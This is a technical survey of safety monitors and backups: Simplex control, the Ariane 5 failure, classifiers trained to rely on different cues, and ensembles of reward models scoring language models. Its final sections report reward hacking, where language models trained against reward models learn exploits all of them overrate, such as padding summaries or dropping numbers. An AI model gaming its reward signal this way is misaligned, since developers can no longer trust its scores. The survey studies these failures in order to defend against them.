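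Simplex therefore relies on one member of the portfolio much more than on the others. According to Foo's slides summarizing the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, reliability comes from a simple and dependable core, not from the degree of diversity. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the core doesn't have to do everything the main controller does. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a new and elaborate normal controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

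*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, calls the set of states from which the backup guarantees recovery the *recoverable region*. This region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. The paper calls systems that let an unverified controller act only within such limits *runtime assurance*.

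One way to test whether a state is recoverable is to simulate the backup from there. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use two functions for this. The first, *h*, is at least zero when the aircraft respects its limits, such as a minimum altitude. The second, *h*_b, is at least zero in a small set of states, such as level flight, that the aircraft will never leave under the backup. If *x*_*t* is the state that the backup would reach after *t* seconds, the present state is recoverable if

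min( *h*_b(*x*_*T*), smallest *h*(*x*_*t*) for *t* from 0 to *T* ) ≥ 0

In words, the backup has to respect the limits for the next *T* seconds and end up somewhere it can stay.

### A car approaching a wall

The switching rule is easy to work out for a car that can only speed up or brake. Let *d* be its distance from a wall in metres and *v* its speed in metres per second. The backup controller brakes at a constant rate *b*, so the car needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. The recoverable region is every combination of distance and speed with *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*). At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and *b* = 5 m/s², the car must be at least 40 metres from the wall.

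A monitor that waits until 40 metres is too late, because it looks at the car only every so often. If it checks every Δ seconds and the main controller can accelerate at up to *a*, the backup has to take over when

*d* < *v*Δ + ½*a*Δ² + (*v* + *a*Δ)²/(2*b*)

The first two terms are the farthest the car can travel before the next check, and the last is the stopping distance from the highest speed it can reach by then. With *a* = 3 m/s², the rule gives these distances at 20 m/s:

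| Braking rate the monitor assumes | Time between checks | Backup takes over at |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 0.1 s | 43.2 m |
| 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 56.6 m |
| 8 m/s² | 0.1 s | 27.8 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0.1 s | 70.7 m |

A better backup or a faster monitor leaves the main controller in charge for longer. The last row shows the drawback of caution. If the road is sometimes wet and the brakes can then slow the car at only 3 m/s², a monitor that allows for this switches to the backup 27 metres earlier than necessary whenever the road is dry. If the monitor instead assumes 5 m/s² and the road is wet, it switches at 43.2 metres, as designed, and the car hits the wall at almost 12 m/s. The monitor and the backup rely on the same model of the brakes, so an error in that model makes both fail.

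The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the main controller regains control once the system is safe and stable. Applying this rule too literally causes trouble in the braking example. After a tenth of a second of braking from 43.2 metres, the car is travelling at 19.5 m/s at 41.25 metres, and the threshold for that speed is 41.17 metres. The main controller would regain control at once, might accelerate, and would lose control again at the next check. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues warn in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) that alternating between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable. A common remedy is to require a wider margin for switching back to the main controller than for switching to the backup.

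### Tests in the air and in simulation

The F-16 fighter has a backup of this kind for its pilot. In May 2016 a student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic system predicted the collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system requires no information about why the pilot is diving, and a monitor can likewise supervise a neural network without any analysis of the network.

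Singletary and colleagues tested a more gradual version on a modified F-16. Their system mixes the pilot's command with the backup's. The backup's share, λ, is 0 well inside the recoverable region and rises to 1 at its edge. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within every limit on altitude, position and g-force, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is good evidence that the monitor and backup work on a real aircraft, but a human was flying, and there were far too few tests to estimate a rare failure rate.

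A test with a learned controller comes from Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, where a neural network flies a simulated drone through forests. The network first learned by copying a planner with access to information that the drone lacks. On recorded flights its errors were tiny, 0.02 to 0.04 m/s, and in flight it failed all 60 missions, because it had learned to repeat its own last command. Further training, in which the planner corrected the network during its own flights, raised success to 21.1%. Lee then added a "shield" with no learned parts:

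- It remembers what the depth camera has seen for 15 seconds, since the camera covers only 73 degrees.
- It alters commands that would bring the drone too close to a remembered obstacle, and limits speed in directions the camera can't see.
- If the drone gets too close anyway, the shield takes over, backs it out along the path it has just flown, and nudges it towards the next waypoint.
- It holds the drone in place if the network stops producing decisions.

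Lee flew the same 180 missions with and without the shield. Crashes fell from 72.2% to 22.2% and successes rose from 21.1% to 52.2%, while timeouts rose from 2.8% to 23.3%. The gain was largest in the densest forests, where successes rose from 6.7% to 46.7%. Five other versions of the network gained about as much. The result also held on the 144 missions Lee had not used to improve the shield.

The network alone crashed on nearly three-quarters of its missions, which left a lot of room for improvement. With the shield, the drone still crashed on more than a fifth, which is not safe. The shield has no formal guarantee, and the drone averaged less than 1.4 m/s. Lee had also not yet run the planned baselines, so we know the gain over the network alone but not over the best single method for the same missions.

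### Missed trouble and needless switches

A monitor can fail to switch when it should, and it can switch when it needn't. Let *p* be the chance that the main controller would fail on a mission if left alone, *m* the chance that the monitor misses this, and *r* the chance that the backup fails after taking over in real trouble. On other missions the monitor switches needlessly with probability *n*, and the backup then fails with probability *s*. The whole system fails with probability

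*p*[*m* + (1 − *m*)*r*] + (1 − *p*)*ns*

If *p* = 1%, *m* = 10%, *r* = 5%, *n* = 20% and *s* = 1%, the system fails on 0.34% of missions, about a third as often as the main controller alone. Needless switches cause more than half of these failures. A more sensitive monitor setting that halves the misses but doubles the needless switches raises the failure rate to 0.49%. A backup that is safe but limited also reduces performance every time it takes over, even when nothing fails.

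Designers can often choose which kind of error a monitor makes. For an inverted pendulum controlled by a neural network, Nesti and colleagues calculated a region from which the backup is sure to regain balance. Their method never overestimates this region, so if the equations describe the pendulum correctly, the monitor's only errors are needless switches. For their other test machine, a small rover, unsafe situations were too varied to put into equations, so they used simple limits on speed and on distance from obstacles. These limits are easy to check but don't come with the same proof.

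Improving the backup enlarges the recoverable region, which removes needless switches without adding misses. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two backups for a simulated quadrotor following a looping path under a ceiling. A backup based on a formula could recover from 60% of the states tested, and one trained for the purpose from 84%. Near the ceiling, the figures were 35.5% and 69.3%. Several other methods with smaller or less suitable recoverable regions kept the quadrotor just as safe but forced it to cut the loop short.

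The monitor can also misjudge the present state, whatever its switching rule. In Lee's tests, between 26% and 36% of the drone network's decisions were blind, meaning that the drone was heading somewhere the camera couldn't see or had no valid depth reading for. The simulated drone also took 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a command, then responded gradually, with a time constant of half a second. At 1.3 m/s it would drift almost a metre after a command to stop. An earlier safety layer in the same system guaranteed a stop within the space the camera had measured, but the guarantee didn't apply because it assumed a quicker response.

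A backup can also do harm. In a pilot test of the first version of Lee's shield, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the shield was controlling the drone, and 8 of its 10 collisions were with obstacles beside or behind the camera. The monitor had correctly detected that the drone was in danger, but the backup then flew it into something else. After Lee revised the shield, 6 of its 7 collisions were with obstacles in view.

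### A backup with the same fault

If the backup always fails when the main controller does, *r* in the calculation above is 100% and the system fails on 1.2% of missions, more often than with no backup. On the first Ariane 5 flight, on 4 June 1996, the backup failed along with the main unit.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) describes a rocket with two identical units that measured its attitude and motion. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch over at once. About 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, software in each unit tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded the maximum of 32,767 and caused an error. As the specification required, each unit reported the failure and shut down its processor. The backup shut down first, and the active unit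 followed at most 72 milliseconds later, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. It read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply, began to break up, and destroyed itself.

The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal velocity more slowly. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because Ariane 4 had once needed it in case of a late hold in the countdown. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save processor time, reasoning that those values could never get too large.

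Each unit detected its own error immediately, but the response relied on a false assumption. The inquiry traces this to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults, for which it makes sense to shut down a broken unit and use its twin. A design error affects both twins, so the rule switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment". One of the inquiry's recommendations, listed in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, is that no sensor should stop sending its best available data.

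Two separately written programs might have saved the rocket, since a second team might have protected the conversion or stopped the calculation at lift-off. But both teams would have worked from the same requirements, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of them. The specification also required the units to shut down after any error. Melliar-Smith had noted in 1983 that testing, mathematical proof and recovery blocks all depend on a correct specification. According to the inquiry, a realistic ground test with the new flight path, which nobody ran, would have exposed the fault.

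*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicated learned components can share design faults, and recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors. Nesti and colleagues go further and keep the backup, the monitor and the sensor readings in a protected part of the computer, with its own memory and processing time, so that a crash, delay or cyber-attack on the neural network's side shouldn't reach them.

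### Disagreement as the alarm

The Airbus A310 uses a different kind of alarm for its slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. Two different programs run on two microprocessors, and the system continuously compares their outputs and disconnects after a fixed delay if they differ by more than a set amount. Knight and Leveson explain that this is enough because the crew has backup procedures for continuing the flight and landing safely.

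This monitor doesn't need a recoverable region, a prediction of where the aircraft is heading, or a way to identify which program is wrong. The two processors don't run in step, so their outputs can differ briefly when nothing is wrong. As with other monitors, there is a trade-off between misses and needless switches, which here depends on the size of the permitted difference and the length of the delay. The comparison can also miss shared failures, which Knight and Leveson found to be far more common than expected by chance.

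Disconnecting the system works on the A310 because the aircraft can land without it. Ariane 5 could not steer without attitude data, so an alarm that only disconnected the faulty units would have led to the same crash. A rocket needs a backup that keeps working when the main unit's software is wrong.

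## Classifiers trained to rely on different cues

Two programs can have different code and still rely on the same assumption about what to look at. Dietterich therefore proposes "knowledge-level portfolios" as well as portfolios of algorithms, meaning systems that understand the same thing in several ways. His example of an arch comes from *Learning Meaning*, a section of Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, in which a child playing with blocks wonders why some structures force you to let go of a toy car as you push it. The child ends up describing an arch both as two upright blocks with a third on top and as something you can't push a car through without changing hands.

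Each description can work where the other fails. The Gateway Arch in St. Louis looks nothing like three blocks, but a giant pushing a car through it would still have to change hands. In *Structure and Function*, Minsky adds that which description is better depends on your purpose. Thinking of an arch as a tunnel helps with a transport problem, and thinking of it as a top held up by sides helps when you need to reach something high.

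The child found the second description by playing with a car. An image classifier usually learns only from labelled photos, so any second description has to come from the same photos as the first.

### Training data that fits several cues

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that learns to tell cows from camels. Every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier can label every photo correctly by looking only at the animal or only at the ground. These two rules give different answers for a cow in the desert, but the training set contains no such photo. Such data is *underspecified*, meaning that it fits several rules equally well.

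In symbols, the candidates are all the classifiers *f* whose average error *L*(*f*) on data from the training source is at most some small number ε:

*F*^ε = { *f* : *L*(*f*) ≤ ε }

Testing on fresh photos from the same source can't separate these candidates, since they all do well there. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts that D'Amour and colleagues showed underspecified training can produce models that score equally on such tests but behave differently under stress tests. In one collection of chest X-rays, for example, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in their chest to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the drain and then do worse on the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

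Neural networks tend to favor simple cues. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photo of a vehicle in the other. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. The trained networks did no better than guessing when the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, but did as well as before when they shuffled the vehicles, so the networks had learned only the digit. On artificial data, networks relied on the simplest cue even when it could give at most 95% accuracy and harder cues could give 100%. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a preference of this kind for the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, in one simple mathematical setting.

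### Training heads to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, deliberately trains classifiers to rely on different cues. Besides the labelled training photos, it needs unlabelled photos from the new setting and labels for a few of them.

1. One network turns each photo into a list of features. Several small output layers, called *heads*, each make a prediction from that list.
2. Every head learns to predict the training labels.
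3. During the same training, a penalty discourages any two heads from giving related answers on the unlabelled photos.
4. A person labels a few of the new photos on which the heads differ most, and the head that gets the most of them right becomes the classifier.

The training minimises

Σ_*i* *L*(*f*_*i*) + λ₁ Σ_{*i*≠*j*} *I*(*f*_*i*, *f*_*j*) + λ₂ Σ_*i* *R*(*f*_*i*)

where *L* is a head's error on the labelled photos and the two λs set the strength of the penalties. *I* is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled photos:

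*I*(*f*_*i*, *f*_*j*) = Σ_{*a*,*b*} *p*(*a*, *b*) log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of photos for which head *i* predicts *a* and head *j* predicts *b*. The sum is zero if one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. *R* measures how far a head's overall mix of predictions differs from an expected mix, such as the one in the training labels.

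Suppose the unlabelled set has 25 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 25 camels on grass and 25 camels on sand, and one head has learned to look at the ground. A second head could do any of these things on the new photos (penalties in bits):

| The second head's answers | Mutual information, *I* | Wrong mix of answers, *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the ground too | 1 | 0 |
| Always contradict the ground head | 1 | 0 |
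| "Camel" for every photo | 0 | 1 |
| Go by the animal | 0 | 0 |

The head in the second row always contradicts the ground head but still relies on the ground, which is why Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement. The head in the third row always gives the same answer, which is unrelated to the ground head's answers, so they also need *R* to penalize it. Only the animal head avoids both penalties.

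To choose between the ground head and the animal head, DivDis gets labels for photos on which their predictions are far apart. For a cow on sand, the ground head might give "cow" a probability of 3% and the animal head 96%, so labeling that one photo is enough to choose between them. A photo picked at random would be useless half the time, because both heads are right about cows on grass and camels on sand.

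DivDis chooses one head for the whole new setting, whereas SATzilla chooses a solver for each problem. The rejected heads may be worth keeping in case the setting changes again, but someone would then have to supply new labels.

### Results with the cues fully tied together

Lee and colleagues' main test used Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting a water bird or a land bird onto a background of water or land. In the original training set, about 5% of the images have a mismatched background. The researchers removed these, so the background predicted the bird perfectly. They did the same with celebrity faces, where lipstick predicted an open mouth, and with sentence pairs, where words such as "never" predicted a contradiction. Each score below is for the combination of label and misleading cue on which the method did worst:

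| Method | Birds | Faces | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Standard training | 7.0% | 57.0% | 22.8% |
| JTT | 26.5% | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |

JTT and Group DRO give more weight to hard or neglected training examples, so they can't help much when the training data has no examples that break the pattern. DivDis also had unlabelled images and 16 labels from the new setting. In a fairer comparison, where other methods also had labels from the new setting, DivDis with 4 labels beat two ways of retraining a standard network with 128 labels.

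DivDis's advantage mostly disappears when the mismatched images are left in. On the original Waterbirds, JTT scored 86.7% and DivDis 85.6% when the researchers could tune both methods on the worst group's accuracy. On the original faces, JTT led by 81.1% to 55.0%. DivDis led on both sets when the researchers could tune only on average accuracy, which is more realistic if nobody knows what the misleading cue is.

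The gains were also smaller on real medical data. On tumour images from a hospital not in the training data, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best competitor that also used unlabelled images. For the X-rays without a drain, the chance of ranking a diseased patient above a healthy one rose only from 71.7% to 73.7%.

### Ensembles that differ only in random seed

The usual way to build an ensemble is to train the same network several times from different random starting points, or *seeds*. Two such networks together scored 34.8% on the worst group of the modified Waterbirds, which is better than the single network's 7.0% but still worse than guessing. When Lee and colleagues used labels to pick the better of the two, the score rose only to 36.0%, because neither network had learned to rely on the bird.

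Shah and colleagues also found, on their artificial data, that independently trained networks made their mistakes on the same cases, except when the cues were equally simple. Even similarly simple cues may not be enough to make networks differ, though. In a toy task with three such cues, Lee and colleagues found that separately trained networks all used a roughly equal mix, while the DivDis heads specialised.

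*FAIR-Ensemble* (2023), however, found that ensembles of identically configured networks improved accuracy on the worst-off groups, even groups that were rare in the training data. Shuffling the order of the training images was enough to make the networks usefully different. The ensembles probably helped because each network learned something from the rare examples, and different networks learned different things. The modified Waterbirds dataset had no such examples.

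Real images seem to lie between these extremes. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) took several independently trained models and selected the 20% of images with the highest risk of a shortcut for each one. Pairs of models had about 26% of these images in common in one test on skin photos and 53% in one on chest X-rays, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

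### Unlabelled data in which the cues come apart

If the new photos also show only cows on grass and camels on sand, the head that relies on the animal and the head that relies on the ground agree on all of them, and DivDis penalises the pair as if they were copies. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) shows the effect in a related method, in which models label new photos and then train on their own labels. When hair colour was tied to gender in the new photos as well, two kinds of model labelled the photos almost perfectly but learned almost nothing from training on those labels.

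*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers labelled data from several environments, where γ measures how much the misleading cue varies between them. If γ is zero, even unlimited data can fail to identify the right features, whatever method is used. If γ is positive and the variation is rich enough, learning becomes possible. In one case, the amount of data needed grows as 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. A few very different environments can therefore help more than many similar ones.

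The proportion of mismatched photos matters too. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method from about the same time. D-BAT trains one network after another, and its penalty is smallest when a new network contradicts the earlier one on every unlabelled photo. For the cows and camels, the two penalties treat the correct pair of classifiers, one for the animal and one for the ground, very differently:

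| New photos on which animal and ground match | DivDis penalty for the correct pair | Disagreement in the correct pair (D-BAT seeks 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 0% |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0% | 1 bit | 100% |

DivDis should therefore work best when the cues match on half the photos, and D-BAT when they never match. Benoit and colleagues confirmed this with images of digits and vehicles. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the proportion of matches moved away from its best value, and tuning the strength of the penalty didn't make up the loss. A designer with only unlabelled photos doesn't know how often the cues match, and needs labels to find out.

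*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that several losses researchers use to make classifiers disagree don't reliably maximize disagreement, even with unlimited data. It proposes a replacement that could also be used in methods like D-BAT.

### Why more heads don't help much

Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone can't ensure that one of the heads finds the right cue, even when there are many heads. For two new photos, a cow on sand and a camel on grass, three heads could answer "camel, cow", "camel, camel" and "cow, cow". Any two of these heads agree on at most one photo, yet none gets both right. For *n* photos, there can be 2*n* − 1 heads such that any two agree on at most half the photos and none is right on more than half. There are over a million ways to label twenty photos as cow or camel.

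The method works because networks tend towards some answers and away from others, depending on their design and earlier training. Benoit and colleagues found that using the second-best network instead of the best lowered scores by up to 20 points, and that extra heads didn't recover the loss. On the modified Waterbirds, the second-best network for DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, even though an oracle picked the head. The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. In one pair of tests with D-BAT, a simple network scored 89% and a more elaborate one 57%, but with different unlabelled images the scores were 55% and 77%.

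In their own test with four cues, Lee and colleagues used images that were each a grid of four pictures, any one of which was enough to predict the training label. With four heads, the best head for each cue scored 99% on digits, 75% on house numbers, 66% on clothes and 53% on photos of objects, where guessing gives 50%. The portfolio barely covered the photos, even though a reference network showed that cue was learnable by reaching 69% on it.

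Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each member a different architecture and different earlier training. The N-version experiments with language models are consistent with this, since using different models protected better than varying the prompt.

### Choosing a head, or raising an alarm

People can also choose between heads by using heat maps instead of labels. Lee and colleagues mapped the parts of an image that influenced each head. For one training image of a digit and a vehicle, both heads gave the same answer, but one map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. A person who knows that the vehicle is the right cue can choose a head from that single image. This works only if people can recognise the right cue on a map, which is easy for a truck but may be hard for a tumour.

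*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* develops the idea of finding where candidate models disagree. It searches for the cheapest intervention on which two causal models that fit the same observations make different predictions. Carrying out that intervention would show which model to reject.

If nobody can supply an answer, disagreement between the models can still be a warning. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) trained ensembles of three networks on digits whose colour revealed the label. The networks disagreed on virtually every test image, each with full confidence, though weaker shortcuts did not have this effect. Such disagreement can reveal that a shared cue has vanished, but it is less likely to reveal that the cue has become misleading, because networks that all identify animals by the ground they stand on will agree that a cow in the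 desert is a camel.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several classifier heads on overhead images to detect unfamiliar ones, with an adjustable weight on disagreement between the heads. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the method also accepted 37% to 41% of unfamiliar ones on one dataset. Going from two heads to seven made little difference.

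### Diversity training beyond image labels

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested whether ensembles of networks trained to differ from one another do better on unfamiliar data than ordinary seed ensembles, whose networks differ only in their random seed. For images, Yunis trained a simple classifier on the features each ensemble had learned. Seed ensembles were a strong baseline, doing much better than a single network with more parameters. Ensembles trained with a penalty that pushed the networks to differ in which images they treated as similar did substantially better still.

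No version of this penalty made an ensemble of language models better than a seed ensemble at predicting unfamiliar text. Yunis also tried penalising networks for making similar predictions, and giving extra weight to words that other networks had predicted wrongly or too confidently. None of these methods made a significant difference. Researchers usually build reward models from language models, so these methods may not improve ensembles of reward models either.

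## Several reward models scoring one language model

Most of a chatbot's answers can't be checked against an answer key, so developers train it on what people prefer. They collect comparisons in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then train a second network, the *reward model*, to score answers in a way that predicts those choices, and train the chatbot to earn high scores. The reward model serves as the checker but makes mistakes, and training teaches the chatbot to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Developers can use several reward models, in the hope that if one overrates an answer, another will give it a low score.

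In the standard form, a reward model *R* gives answer *a* to prompt *x* the score *R*(*x*, *a*), and the predicted chance that people prefer *a* to *b* is

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*(*x*, *a*) − *R*(*x*, *b*)))

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points an 88% chance.

Researchers commonly use the scores in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* generates *n* answers from the unchanged chatbot and returns the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement learning* trains the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original. Researchers measure that distance by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the trained chatbot gives every answer the same probability as the original did.

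### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set up the experiment that most later work copies. A large "gold" reward model stands in for people. The researchers train a smaller "proxy" reward model on the gold model's preferences, then optimise a language model against the proxy while measuring both scores. The proxy score keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the gold score as rising roughly with the square root of the language model's KL divergence from the original model, then declining. This decline is called *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*. Penalising the KL divergence didn't measurably raise the gold score that a model could reach at a given divergence.

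The decline happens because the proxy learned from a fixed set of comparisons. When it overrates some kind of answer, training makes that kind more common. The language model then moves towards answers unlike any in the comparisons, and the proxy's errors on those may be even larger.

### Three ways to combine the scores

With *k* reward models, the simplest rule is the mean:

*R*_mean = (*R*₁ + … + *R*_*k*) / *k*

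Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared it with two more cautious rules. One takes the minimum, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

*R*_min = min(*R*₁, …, *R*_*k*)

*R*_pen = *R*_mean − λ × (1/*k*) Σ_*i* (*R*_*i* − *R*_mean)²

The sum divided by *k* is the variance of the scores, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Suppose three reward models score a sound answer and two bad ones, with λ = 0.5:

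| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 6, 5, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Bad answer that the first model overrates | 14, 3, 4 | 7 | 3 | −5.3 |
| Bad answer that all three overrate | 9, 8, 10 | 9 | 8 | 8.7 |

If the language model can produce only the first two answers, the first reward model alone and the mean both score the bad one higher, while the minimum and the penalty both score the sound one higher. Once the language model can also produce the third answer, every rule gives that answer the highest score. Its three scores differ by exactly as much as the sound answer's do, so a larger λ wouldn't put the sound answer ahead.

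Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. The formula for preferences depends only on the difference between two scores, so a reward model could add 20 points to every answer for one prompt without changing its predictions. That model would then have no effect on the minimum for that prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

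### The two founding experiments

Coste and colleagues used the gold-and-proxy design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In half of the experiments, they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to approximate how often human raters disagree.

With best-of-*n* sampling and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules raised the final gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the penalised mean showed no over-optimisation, but the plain mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

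Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare *pretrain ensembles*, whose five members were pretrained separately, with *finetune ensembles*, whose members share their pretraining and differ only in fine-tuning. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news without factual errors.

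On ordinary test data the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more when choosing among new answers. Two reward models with different pretraining picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time on the two preference tasks. On the Reddit task, a larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model:

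| Reward models used for choosing | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| One, on average | 85.3% |
| Five that differ in fine-tuning only | 87.3% |
| Five that differ from pretraining onwards | 90% |

Reward models that differ only in fine-tuning seem to represent the data in much the same way, like the seed ensembles of classifiers in the previous section. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces computation by putting three output heads on one shared network. This design performed about as well as three separate reward models, but it has the same limitation because the heads share all of their pretraining.

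The two teams disagree about the best rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse overall and the mean was the best or close to it, though cautious rules did slightly better with the smaller reward models on the Reddit task. Random labelling errors and small networks both produce mistakes peculiar to one reward model, and cautious rules block these well. That would explain why Coste and colleagues, whose main results used noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, saw such a large benefit from cautious rules.

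Both teams compared ensembles with the average single reward model, which is easier to beat than the best one. The difference between these two baselines may be small here, because the members have nearly equal accuracy and a developer would have little basis for choosing the best one beforehand.

### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five exploits that survived the pretrain ensemble. Assistants trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the post. Models trained to write accurate news summaries made them very short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors.

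In each case the members of the ensemble rewarded the same change. For example, people had slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and the reward models extended that preference to summaries far longer than any people had compared. Ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but far from the training data they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Then neither taking the minimum score nor penalizing disagreement can detect the error.

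### Training as a search for shared failures

Unlike the formulas given to solvers in the earlier cases, the answers the reward models score depend on the portfolio's weaknesses. The language model produces these answers, and training favours the ones on which the reward models fail together. A failure rate measured on ordinary answers therefore overstates how well the reward models cover for one another.

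If two reward models each badly overrate one answer in 100, independently, then both overrate one answer in 10,000. Among 12,500 sampled answers, there is a 71% chance of at least one that both overrate, and if the overrating is large enough, that answer is selected. With five independent reward models, the chance that the sample contains an answer all five overrate falls to about one in a million. But if all five overrate one answer in 1,000, the sample almost certainly contains such an answer. Reinforcement learning can do more damage than sampling, because once it finds answers that all the reward models overrate, it makes the language model produce them more often.

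Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the general case. They split each reward model's error into a shared part *c* and an individual part *u*, all independent of one another. For *k* reward models,

variance of the mean's error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*k*

expected disagreement = ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × Var(*u*)

Adding reward models reduces only the part of the error that is specific to each model, and disagreement among the models doesn't measure the part they share. The scores alone can't reveal a shared error, because if the true quality of an answer were one point lower and every reward model's error one point higher, all the scores would be the same.

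If the errors have roughly a normal distribution and the mean's error has variance *v*, choosing the best of *K* answers overstates quality by at most

√(2*v* log *K*)

on average, apart from any constant error that affects all answers to a prompt equally. Going from 16 answers to 12,500 raises this limit by 84%. In one of their tests, four reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. In the simplest version of their model, that implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between errors, and even an unlimited number of such reward models would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all the others.

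Afrin and Shihab then compared rules for choosing among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Choosing by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, choosing by the minimum score 10.8%, and using the single best reward model 7.5%. These differences were within the margin of error. A selector that always picked a correct answer when there was one would have scored 37%. The ensemble therefore missed most of the available gain, even though choosing among 32 answers involves far less optimisation than training does. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) had more success with a learned combination of weak judges and reward models, again without training the language model against the scores. The combination cut the gap between what a model can answer correctly and what the system can pick out by 14.5% on average.

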